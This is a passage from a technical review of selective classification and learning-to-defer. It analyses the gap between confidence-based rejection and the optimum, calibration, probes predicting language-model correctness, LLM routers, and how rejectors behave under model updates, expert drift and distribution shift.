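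The example's classifier is right 56.25% of the time, so the benchmark accuracy at 50% coverage is 100%. Rejecting by confidence accepts types A and C, on which the classifier is right 50% of the time, 50 percentage points below the benchmark. The best possible rejector accepts A and B, on which the classifier is right 82.5% of the time, still 17.5 points below. To close that gap, a rejector would have to identify the individual patients whose labels differ from the usual one for their type, and the input doesn't contain that information.

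Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms. The table applies these terms to the confidence ranking, assuming unlimited test data and no distribution shift.

| Term | What it measures | What it depends on | Size at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Error of the best possible classifier on accepted inputs | The data, and which inputs the score accepts | 5 points |
| Approximation error | This classifier's additional error on accepted inputs | The classifier and the data | 45 points |
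| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | The score, compared with this classifier's errors | 32.5 points |
| Sampling noise | Chance variation in a limited test set | The number of test examples | 0 |
| Optimisation and shift | Incomplete training, and differences between training and test data | The training process and the place of use | 0 |

(Their formula for approximation error, |η_h − η|, measures this additional error only where label 1 is the more likely label, as it is on all four types.)

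The terms add up to 82.5 points, more than the gap of 50, because accepting type C counts as both approximation error and ranking error. Label noise and approximation error alone always add up to the error rate on accepted inputs, which is at least as large as the gap. The five terms are therefore more useful as a list of possible causes than as separate shares of the gap. For a fixed classifier, we can split the gap exactly into two parts. Here, a better ranking would recover 32.5 points, and the remaining 17.5 come from label noise on types A and B.

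Correcting the classifier would help more than reordering its answers, because the joint optimum at this coverage is right 95% of the time.

In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the gap was smaller for larger networks on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, and larger for images on which human annotators disagreed. They found similar patterns with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Averaged over all coverages, the gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The comparison between easy and noisy questions is weaker evidence about label noise because they sorted questions by agreement between people and language models, so a question with a clear answer could count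 as noisy because models tend to get it wrong.

### Why recalibration rarely changes the order

Developers often try to fix overconfidence by *recalibration*, which converts each confidence value into a more accurate one. If a higher confidence always converts to a higher value, the inputs stay in the same order, so at any given coverage the system accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors. Recalibration of this kind can help a hospital predict its error rate or apply a penalty for refusing, but it can't correct ranking errors. Some methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every input in a range of confidences the same value, so the system can no longer rank inputs within that range.

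The most common calibration method, *temperature scaling*, divides all of a network's raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. This preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are two labels, but an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows that it can change the ranking when there are three or more.

| Raw scores for three labels | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
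|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two moderately likely alternatives to its top class, while the second has one that is almost as likely as its top class and one that is unlikely. Raising the temperature makes the weaker alternatives more likely, which lowers the first input's top probability more than the second's.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is incomplete, since the order stays reversed after the temperature passes the crossing point, as it does at every higher temperature in the example. How often swaps matter therefore has to be measured, and the evidence suggests a small effect. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls the change in the accuracy-coverage curve "negligible", and the joint paper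 cites other researchers who measured small improvements. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate for all three of the joint paper's networks but left the gap largely unchanged.

Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that only scores that can reorder inputs, including those that use a network's features, consistently reduce ranking error. But neither Self-Adaptive Training nor ensembling adds a head to a fixed classifier. Both also change the classifier's answers, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that such training methods make it hard to separate better ranking from better accuracy.

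### Error predictors on real networks

A separate experiment by Rabanser and Papernot comes closer to testing a learned head. They trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to fit a small network that predicted errors from the 512 numbers in the classifier's last layer of features. This network is therefore a representation-aware head with internal access. They trained it by loss regression and compared its output with one minus the classifier's confidence, repeating this after every pass through the training data.

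On CIFAR-10, the head's advantage barely changed during training for any method. On CIFAR-100, it rose substantially for ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed nearly constant for Self-Adaptive Training and ensembles. On Stanford Cars, it rose further for ordinary networks, also rose for Self-Adaptive Training, and changed little for ensembles. So an ordinary network's features can contain usable information about its errors that its confidence lacks. Because temperature scaling didn't remove the effect, uniform overconfidence is unlikely to explain all of it.

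These results measure how much the head's advantage has changed since the first pass, so the line could be flat even if the head had an advantage from the start. The head also learned from labels that the classifier had never used. Some of its advantage might disappear if the classifier trained on those examples too, as we would expect from Gollakota and colleagues' dilemma.

A head can have an advantage without changing the ranking, although Rabanser and Papernot write that the advantage "precisely quantifies" the remaining ranking error. Suppose a classifier reports confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80 on types A, B and D, where its probabilities of being right are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55. Its confidences rank the three types perfectly, but a head that gave the true error rates would still have an advantage of 0.035. Recalibration alone could provide the same improvement.

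The reverse inference is sounder. If even an unlimited head would have almost no advantage, the classifier's confidence must be close to its true accuracy on nearly all inputs, which limits how badly it can rank them. At coverage c, the ranking error can be at most

√(2 · advantage / c).

Rabanser and Papernot give this limit without dividing by c, and their version can fail at low coverage. Suppose a classifier is 100% confident but always wrong on 10% of inputs, and 99% confident and always right on the rest. The best head has an advantage of about 0.10, so their limit on the ranking error is 0.45. But at 10% coverage the system accepts only errors when it could have accepted only correct answers, so the ranking error is 1. A small average advantage therefore offers little reassurance to a hospital that plans to automate only the cases where its model is most confident, because a rare group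 of confident errors can make up most of the cases the system accepts.

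## Does an error predictor track one model or the difficulty of the input?

Rabanser and Papernot's error predictor used features from inside the classifier whose errors it predicted. Those features also indicate what kind of image the input is, and some images are hard for any classifier, so using them doesn't by itself show that the predictor learned anything specific to that classifier.

Researchers have tested this more directly with language models. They train two predictors of whether model M answers a question correctly, one on M's own activations and the other on a different model's activations for the same questions. If both do equally well, the first may be using only features of the question.

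The issue dates back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which studied two kinds of self-assessment. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being right. P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of whether it will answer correctly. The models could often predict their own success, but a different model might have predicted it equally well.

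This section covers models trained to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They are not trained with deferral losses, but they have the same target as Franc and colleagues' loss regression, the probability that a fixed model is right. Findings about where they get their information should therefore also apply to rejectors trained for a fixed model. These findings have little bearing on joint training, where the target may not depend on any particular classifier.

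The test also concerns only the information a predictor receives, not what it learns to predict. In the four-type example, any network whose activations distinguish types A to D could support a perfect predictor of the classifier's correctness, both before and after the model swap. So a predictor that uses another model's activations can still learn facts about M from the labels.

### Models predicting themselves and each other

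In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict whether a target model had correctly answered exam questions from MMLU. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 examples and tested it on about 3,500 new ones. One version received only the question, and another also received the target's full response. The models came from five families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC, a measure of how well the predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones, for the two largest models.

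| Target model | Predictor | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, especially when Qwen received Llama's response. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a predictor that knows the right answer can check the response against it. Results for smaller models fit this explanation. Gemma3-4B predicted its own correctness with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma3-27B predicted Gemma3-4B's correctness with 83.1% accuracy. In a grid of five targets and five predictors without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every target, though it predicted its own correctness less well than that of the other targets.

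The question-only version is a better test of private information, because knowing the right answer helps less when there is no response to check. Xiao and colleagues stress that Llama and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with similar accuracy in this version, 77.6% and 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well as either model.

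AUROC doesn't have this problem, and the AUROC scores are consistent with a small self-advantage. Qwen's lead over Llama as a predictor is 0.031 when the target is Qwen and 0.006 when the target is Llama. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, its lead should be about the same for both targets. The two smaller question-only pairs with reported AUROC scores show the same pattern. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the grid shows no consistent advantage for self-prediction but doesn't rule out a slight one.

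Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It predicted each model's correctness on MMLU better than a predictor trained on that model alone, with an average accuracy of 82.9% against 80.7%, though it was trained on eight times as many examples. In a version given the question and the chosen answer, removing the name of the model being predicted lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what this predictor learned therefore applied to all eight models.

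### How much the question reveals

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much the question alone contributes to hallucination prediction. They used a small text encoder's representation of each question to predict whether Llama-3-8B's answer was correct. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. Across six datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

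The highest score was on ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama was mostly right in some domains and mostly wrong in others. A predictor that used Llama's own activations scored 0.89 there. Seo and colleagues then regrouped the questions so that the test domains never appeared in training. The encoder's score fell to 0.58 and that of Llama's activations to 0.70, so the gap between them grew from 6 to 13 points. Knowing the domain had accounted for much of both scores. (The domain is a feature of the question, but how often Llama is right in each domain is a fact about Llama.)

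They attribute the remaining gap to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. But a model with 8 billion parameters can extract more from a question than a small encoder can, so part of the gap may come from features of the question that the encoder missed. Another model of similar size would be a fairer comparison.

### How agreement hides model-specific information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made that comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer, and trained *linear probes*, which are predictors based on a weighted sum of the activations. A *self-probe* uses the target model's activations, and an *external probe* uses another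 model's.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no clear advantage. Gemma's self-probes did slightly better than the best external probes on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' errors, so those activations may just contain better information about the questions.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that these results could hide real differences because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose that model N's activations show exactly whether N will be right, and nothing else. An external probe could use them to predict model M's correctness on about 80% of factual questions. If a probe on M's own activations also predicted M's correctness 80% of the time, the two probes would have equal scores. Each would be using information specific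 to a different model, but the equal scores would suggest that neither was.

### Questions on which the models disagree

To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to detect when the other model succeeds and predict the opposite.

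On factual questions, the self-probes now did better than the external probes for all three models on all three datasets, and each difference was statistically significant. More flexible, non-linear probes gave the same result. In mathematics, external probes did about as well as self-probes or better, even on the disagreements.

The reported advantage on factual questions is about 5% of the distance to a perfect score, not 5 points of AUROC. When Ashuach and colleagues also trained external probes on a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the advantages for the original three models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine advantages were no longer significant. Qwen-3-32B's own self-probes had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka.

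The absolute scores on the disagreements were also low. We can calculate them from the reported differences and percentages. On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe scored about 0.75 on the full test set and the best external probe about 0.73. On the disagreements, they scored about 0.53 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. These figures average over layers, but even at the best layer the self-probe scored only about 0.56 on the disagreements, so Gemma's own activations barely predicted which of those questions it would answer correctly.

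Restricting the test to disagreements also puts external probes at a disadvantage. In the example above, the probe that reproduces N's successes exactly is right about M on 80% of all questions but on none of the disagreements, where a self-probe that guessed at random would beat it. So part of the gap may come from N-specific information that makes the external probe wrong on disagreements, rather than from M-specific information in M's activations. Both explanations require some model's activations to contain information specific to that model, but the gap doesn't show how much each contributes.

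Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the disagreements are simply harder questions. They reply that harder questions would hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lost more performance. But external probes would also lose more if they depended on the other model's successes, because those successes are misleading on every disagreement.

An embedding model represents text but doesn't answer questions, so a probe based on one can't be misled by that model's own successes. On the full test sets, self-probes did slightly better than these probes on factual questions, but not on mathematics. This supports the same difference between the two subjects without relying on the disagreements.

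The disadvantage also strengthens the negative result in mathematics, since external probes performed about as well despite it. That result rests mainly on MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 problems, compared with between 142 and 216 on GSM1K.

### Where the factual signal appears

Ashuach and colleagues compared the probes at different depths. On factual disagreements, the self-probe's advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between 25% and 40% of the way through the network, and then grew. They suggest that the later activations reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact it needs, which depends on what that model memorised during training. On MATH, the advantage stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K external probes usually did better than the self-probe. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend mostly on its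 structure, which other models can represent equally well.

Another test left only the names and nouns in each question. Self-probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of the signal may therefore come from how familiar the model is with particular people, places and concepts. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, performance fell to chance.

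### Other comparisons

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Across five model settings, linear probes predicted the human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Probes trained on a model's successes still predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. This shows that what is hard for the model differs from what is hard for students, but other language models might find the same problems hard.

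*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares a model's confidence with the average confidence of many models. For one representative model on each benchmark, the researchers asked 20 times whether it would succeed and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. The average across models predicted the model's correctness better than its own confidence did in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal. However, averaging also removes noise, so a model's own confidence could contain some private information and still do worse than the average.

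Comparing two answers from one model to the same question also holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. Its probes used activations from the question and the first 16 to 128 tokens of the answer. Across different questions, a predictor based on features of the question did about as well as the probes. But the activations helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which a predictor that receives only the question cannot do because it gives both answers the same score.

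Studies of models' behaviour, rather than their correctness, disagree on whether a model can predict or explain itself better than another model can. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned from the same data to predict each other's behaviour just as well as their own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that an outside model predicted other models' behaviour from their records better than those models predicted it themselves. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own choices were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models.

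### What language-model routers learn

A language-model router chooses which of several models should answer a question. If the aim is accuracy alone, difficulty that affects all the models equally doesn't help it choose. The router has to predict which model is more likely to be right, so its success is a practical test of whether model-specific strengths can be predicted from the question.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers for 20 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies.

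| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose a model at random | 48.8% |
| Always use the best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Use the best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Choose a correct model whenever one exists | 91.6% |

The last two methods use the test results, so no real router could apply them directly. But the best router did slightly worse than a rule that depends only on the dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that routers may mostly learn broad distinctions, such as which models are good at mathematics or code. Such information is about the models but coarse, like the table of 14 pathologies in the chest X-ray example. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, the best router chose a correct model 24.6% of the time. Random choice would have done so at most 15% of the time, so the router had some finer information, though not much.

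Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found similar limits with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed in accuracy by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of them simply chose the model that had done best on the most similar training questions. The routers favoured the models that were strongest overall, and their choices hardly changed on questions that few models could answer. Some pairs of routers chose different models on up to 70% of questions but had similar accuracy, because switching from one router to the other gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

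Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000 and fine-tuned a larger text encoder for routing. Average accuracy rose by only 1.24 points and stayed 13.27 points below what a router would score if it always chose a correct model when one existed. Lucky answers explain little of this gap, since about 93% of it remained when the researchers labelled each model by the majority result of ten attempts.

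Commercial routers don't seem to follow difficulty closely either. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings. The association between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability never exceeded 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. In 13 settings, the choice of model depended substantially on which dataset the question came from. None of the routers beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost.

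A weak association with difficulty isn't always a fault. Both models may fail on the hardest questions, as with type D in the deferral example, so sending those questions to the expensive model gains little.

Wang and colleagues also offer a reason why model-specific routing has so little to work with. They described the results of 26 models with one ability score per model and one difficulty score per question. The probability that model i answers question j correctly was

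1/(1 + exp(−(θ_i − d_j))),

where θ_i is the ability and d_j the difficulty. This formula fitted well. Allowing each model to have strengths along eight further dimensions reduced the average log loss only from 0.27 to 0.24. If the formula were exact, the ablest model would be the best choice for every question, and a predictor of any model's correctness would need only the question's difficulty and one number for the model.

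*SkillEval* (2026) counts 723 exceptions to this ordering across five benchmarks, spread over 41 groups of skills. These are questions on which a weaker model did better than a stronger one. The formula treats such cases as chance, but some of them may depend on which facts each model memorised. Another model's activations might not show which facts those are, and a router that receives only the question would have even less information. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest giving routers some evidence from the models, such as the beginning of each model's answer or its confidence after a first attempt.

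## What happens to a trained rejector when the model, the expert or the data change?

A rejector that receives only the input learns how reliable the classifier and the expert were during training. If either of them changes, its output for a given input stays the same. A rejector that also receives the classifier's current output, or a description of the expert, can respond to a change without retraining, but only if the relationship it learned between that information and reliability still holds.

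### After a classifier update

Suppose a vendor retrains the classifier from the four-type example so that it answers 1 on type C and is right there 95% of the time. The best rejector for the old classifier defers types B and C. The fixed-model rule of Soen and colleagues compares the current classifier's expected loss with the expert's, so the system should now answer type C itself. The old rejector still defers type C to the expert, so the error rate there is 20% instead of 5%.

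A hospital might not detect this, because the system's overall accuracy is 80% both before and after the update. Accuracy doesn't change because the system never uses the classifier's new answers on type C. A rejector fitted to the new classifier would raise accuracy to 83.75%. The opposite update does more obvious harm. If the vendor replaces the better classifier with the worse one and the hospital keeps a rejector that defers only type B, accuracy falls from 83.75% to 61.25%, well below the expert's 75% accuracy alone.

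Giving the rejector the classifier's current answer may not solve the problem. The old classifier always answered 0 on type C, so a rejector trained on its errors has no examples of an answer of 1 on type C, and its output for that combination could be anything. A rejector that had learned the label probabilities instead of the old classifier's errors would stay correct without retraining.

Language-model routers have the same problem whenever a provider adds, removes or updates a model. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) lists this "router staleness" among the main ways that routing fails. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) tested a router that receives a text description of each available model. After training, the test replaced the three models the router used most, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with three others. The router sent 98.18% of questions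 to the new models, so it could use models it hadn't seen in training. But its average score was 53.97%, compared with 60.61% for a router trained on the new set.

Some model updates may matter less, because much of what a correctness predictor learns applies to many models. *Generalized Correctness Models* found that its shared predictor carried over better to new language models than to a new dataset.

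### An expert whose accuracy drifts

An expert's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

When the expert's accuracy depends on the time t, the best rejector defers if

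P_t(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

Only the left-hand side, the expert's accuracy, changes with time. Suppose the expert is right on 90% of type B inputs in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, with equal numbers of cases in each. A static rejector trained on all the data learns the average, 75%. This is above the best classifier's 70%, so the rejector defers all day and the system is right on 75% of type B inputs. A rejector that also receives the time would defer only in the morning, and the system would be right on 80%. With the extra-class loss, this rejector's optimal deferral output would fall from 0.474 in the morning to 0.375 in the afternoon, while the output for label 1 would rise from 0.368 to 0.438. If the expert's afternoon accuracy were 80%, the drift would change no decision on type B, because the expert would still be more accurate than the classifier.

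Mou and colleagues tested two rejectors of this kind on sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 images. One has a separate deferral output for each of the 50 positions. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier images, and receives feedback on whether the expert was right about the most recent deferred image. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

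| Rejector | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| One deferral output per position | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

The static rejector lost between 0.9 and 3.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement remained when the recurrent network received no feedback, so most of it came from having learned how the expert's accuracy changes over time. That pattern is another stored fact that can go out of date. In one test, the sequences ran ten steps past the training length, with annotator 54's accuracy 10 points below its level at step 50. The recurrent system did 1.58 points worse than the static one.

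Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern. During a temporary 15-point drop in annotator 454's accuracy, feedback added 0.58 points, compared with 0.37 without the drop. But the system gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect a recovery, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather information. The classifier is easier to monitor, because a hospital can run it on every case, including deferred ones, and check its answers once the diagnoses are confirmed.

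These experiments probably overstate how much drift usually matters. Of 2,571 annotators, 18 had accuracy that fell by more than 10 points during the session, and Mou and colleagues chose their three from those 18. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the recurrent rejector's gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. In a chest X-ray experiment, the recurrent rejector raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. However, the simulated radiologist's drift was at first too small to change any deferral decisions, so they amplified it and described the result as a stress test.

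### Rejectors that receive evidence about the expert

A different doctor coming on duty is a bigger change. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) designed a rejector for experts who were not in its training data. Along with the input, it receives a *context set*, a small sample of cases with the current expert's answers and the true labels. A doctor could provide one by reading a few old cases before a shift.

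With a context set, the rejector learns the accuracy at x of an expert with that particular record, rather than the average accuracy at x of all the experts it was trained on. The trained network stores a general relationship between past answers and future accuracy, and the context set supplies the facts about the individual expert. Replacing the expert therefore changes the output without retraining.

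Tailor and colleagues illustrate the difference with three simulated experts, who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. On one group of inputs the two labels are equally likely, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. The experts' average accuracy is higher, at 59%, so a rejector that perfectly learned this average would defer the whole group to any of them, including the one who is nearly always wrong. In their experiment, the trained single rejector deferred too often to the worst expert and not often enough to the best. The rejector with a context set never deferred to the worst expert and deferred the whole group to the best.

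One version also uses *attention*, which gives more weight to context cases that resemble the current input, so it can detect that a generally weak doctor is good at one kind of case. On image datasets with simulated experts, the advantage over a single rejector shrank as the experts' specialities became more alike.

The method assumes that new experts come from the same population as those in training. Without a context set, the system answered nearly 99% of inputs itself. Tailor and colleagues call this a safe choice, but that depends on the classifier. The example's original classifier would be wrong on 95% of type C inputs. In principle, a rejector could also receive a context set of the classifier's recent answers. After the vendor's update, a few correct answers on type C would then show that the rejector no longer needed to defer those inputs.

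### Inputs from another source

Even if the classifier and the expert stay the same, the cases may change. In the simplest change, familiar types become more or less common. Suppose a rejector accepts types A and B. When the two are equally common, the example's classifier is wrong on 17.5% of accepted inputs. At a hospital where B is four times as common as A, it is wrong on 25%. Every stored probability is still correct, and so is every decision made with a fixed refusal cost, but a threshold chosen to limit selective risk no longer does so.

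Inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when some inputs come from a second source. Let P_in(x) be how common an input is in the familiar source and P_out(x) how common it is in the other. Refusing a familiar input has weight c_in, accepting an unfamiliar one has weight c_out, and a wrong answer on a familiar one has the remaining weight, 1 − c_in − c_out. Accepting x then contributes

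(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · ρ*(x) + c_out · P_out(x)

to the total loss, and refusing it contributes c_in · P_in(x). If we divide both by P_in(x), the rule is to refuse when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · ρ*(x) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

The first term contains the lowest achievable risk from Chow's rule, and the second contains a *density ratio*, which measures how much more common the input is in the unfamiliar source. Without unfamiliar inputs, the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which with c_in = 0.15 and c_out = 0.25 refuses whenever ρ* is above 0.25 and so accepts type A. If more than 12% of the unfamiliar images look like type A, the density ratio for type A exceeds 0.48 and the rule refuses it, although its labels are as clean as before.

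The density ratio depends only on the inputs, so replacing the model does not change it. For a fixed classifier, ρ_h replaces ρ* in the first term, but the second term stays the same. The rule also counts every accepted unfamiliar input as a loss, even if the classifier answers it correctly.

A confidence threshold can't replace the second term. Suppose a classifier has learned two diseases and some patients have a third that was missing from its training data. If the two known diseases are equally likely for a given X-ray, the best classifier for the training data has 50% confidence in each, whether the chance of the third disease is 1% or 99%.

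To use the rule, developers have to estimate the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues compared a method that trains on examples of unfamiliar images with one that uses an existing novelty score and needs no such examples. They used CIFAR-100 as the familiar source and measured the average combined loss across refusal rates. With one of the two novelty scores they tried, the method without examples did better in 7 of 10 comparisons when the unfamiliar test images came from a different source than those in training, but in only 2 of 7 when they came from the same source. A learned detector of unfamiliar inputs can therefore also become outdated if new kinds of unfamiliar inputs appear.

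No method based only on the inputs can detect a change in how the labels depend on the inputs. If the probability of label 1 on type B falls from 0.70 to 0.30 while the images look the same, the density ratio doesn't change, but the classifier is now wrong on 70% of those inputs.

### Learned rejectors on shifted data

Predictors of a language model's correctness often do much worse on new kinds of questions. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained error probes on mathematics problems and applied them to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. These probes had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance, while probes trained on ARC-Challenge scored 0.63 to 0.69.

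*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested how well predictors of a model's code correctness worked on programming languages absent from the predictors' training. For a probe on activations recorded while the model judged the code, AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.779 with Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.851 to 0.704 with gpt-oss-20b. Trained predictors kept a lead of only about 0.05 over the model's own confidence for Qwen, and none for gpt-oss.

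The same experiments compared probes trained on activations from before the model began its answer with probes trained on activations from the end of its code. For Qwen, the two scored almost the same on familiar languages (0.891 before the answer and 0.895 at the end of the code), but the end-of-code probe did better on new languages (0.755 and 0.795). This fits the idea that evidence from the current output helps after a change. The results for gpt-oss suggest the opposite, since the end-of-code probe's large advantage on familiar languages (0.720 and 0.864) almost disappeared on new ones (0.669 and 0.673).

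A model's current output is also less useful if its confidence stays high when it starts making mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this in models for Earth-observation images. Their confidence was related to correctness on clean images, but under the shifts in the study they made errors with confidence too high for a threshold to catch. Rabanser and Papernot found that the selective-classification gap grew as the shift became more severe.

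*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty scores for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in retinal images. One of the learned rejectors received the current outputs of an ensemble. Even on familiar data, it mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not the ensemble had classified them correctly. With noise added to the test images, it kept deferring images that the ensemble got right, so deferral lowered accuracy on the remaining images at every deferral rate. Receiving the ensemble's current outputs didn't prevent this, because the rejector had learned to use them incorrectly.

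The uncertainty scores generally did better, but not all were reliable. SWAG, which measures how much predictions vary across many slightly different versions of a network's weights, did best. Another score, based on randomly switching off parts of the network, made accuracy worse even on familiar images. On images from a different type of camera, every classifier did too badly for the comparison to be meaningful.

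In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a fixed classifier that predicts from weather and river flow whether water is too warm for salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a human review. On the original river, a learned error estimator ranked the classifier's mistakes slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but its average daily loss was higher (0.567 against 0.416).

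At ten new river stations, the classifier was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, but a rule based on its confidence deferred on only 8.2% to 35.6%. Two learned deferral heads deferred on 68.2% to 80.7% of days, but this doesn't show that they chose the right days. On the original river, with a perfect reviewer, the two heads had average daily losses of 1.048 and 1.310, compared with 1 for reviewing every day, so the days they left to the classifier must have included mistakes with large losses.

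Yu and colleagues also found that their error estimator could estimate low risks on a new river, so they added a check that raises the estimated risk to at least 50% for any input far from the training data. The check flagged every day at all ten stations, so the system sent everything to a human. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this gave the lowest loss of any method at eight of them. When people could review only some of the days, the system again had to rank them, and the learned estimator did barely better than confidence. With half the days reviewed by a person who was right 95% of the time, the average daily loss was 1.773 for the estimator and 1.778 for confidence.

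## Does tracking a model's errors amount to representing the model?

A score fitted to a fixed classifier's recorded losses can match the classifier's error rate on every type of input. Whether such a score represents the classifier depends on the criterion for representation. Philosophers have proposed several, and some rejectors meet only some of them.

### Correlation, training and use

One criterion is correlation. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, examine a version that they attribute to Usher. An internal state R represents S if, for every alternative S′ and every other internal state R′,

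P(R | S) > P(R | S′) and P(S | R) > P(S | R′).

Suppose a loss predictor for the example's fixed classifier flags inputs whose estimated error is above 50%. It flags all type C inputs and no others. The classifier makes errors on all four types, so the predictor flags only 54% of the errors. By the first condition, the flag represents type C rather than the classifier's errors. The same problem arises for any rejector that receives only the input, because the rejector's output will always correlate perfectly with some feature of the input.

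Sebastián and Artiga argue that correlation can't distinguish a *metarepresentation*, which is a representation of another representation, from a representation of something in the world. When someone sees a red object moving, the brain first represents the motion and then combines it with the colour. The combined state may correlate at least as well with the earlier state as with the object, but it is supposed to represent the object.

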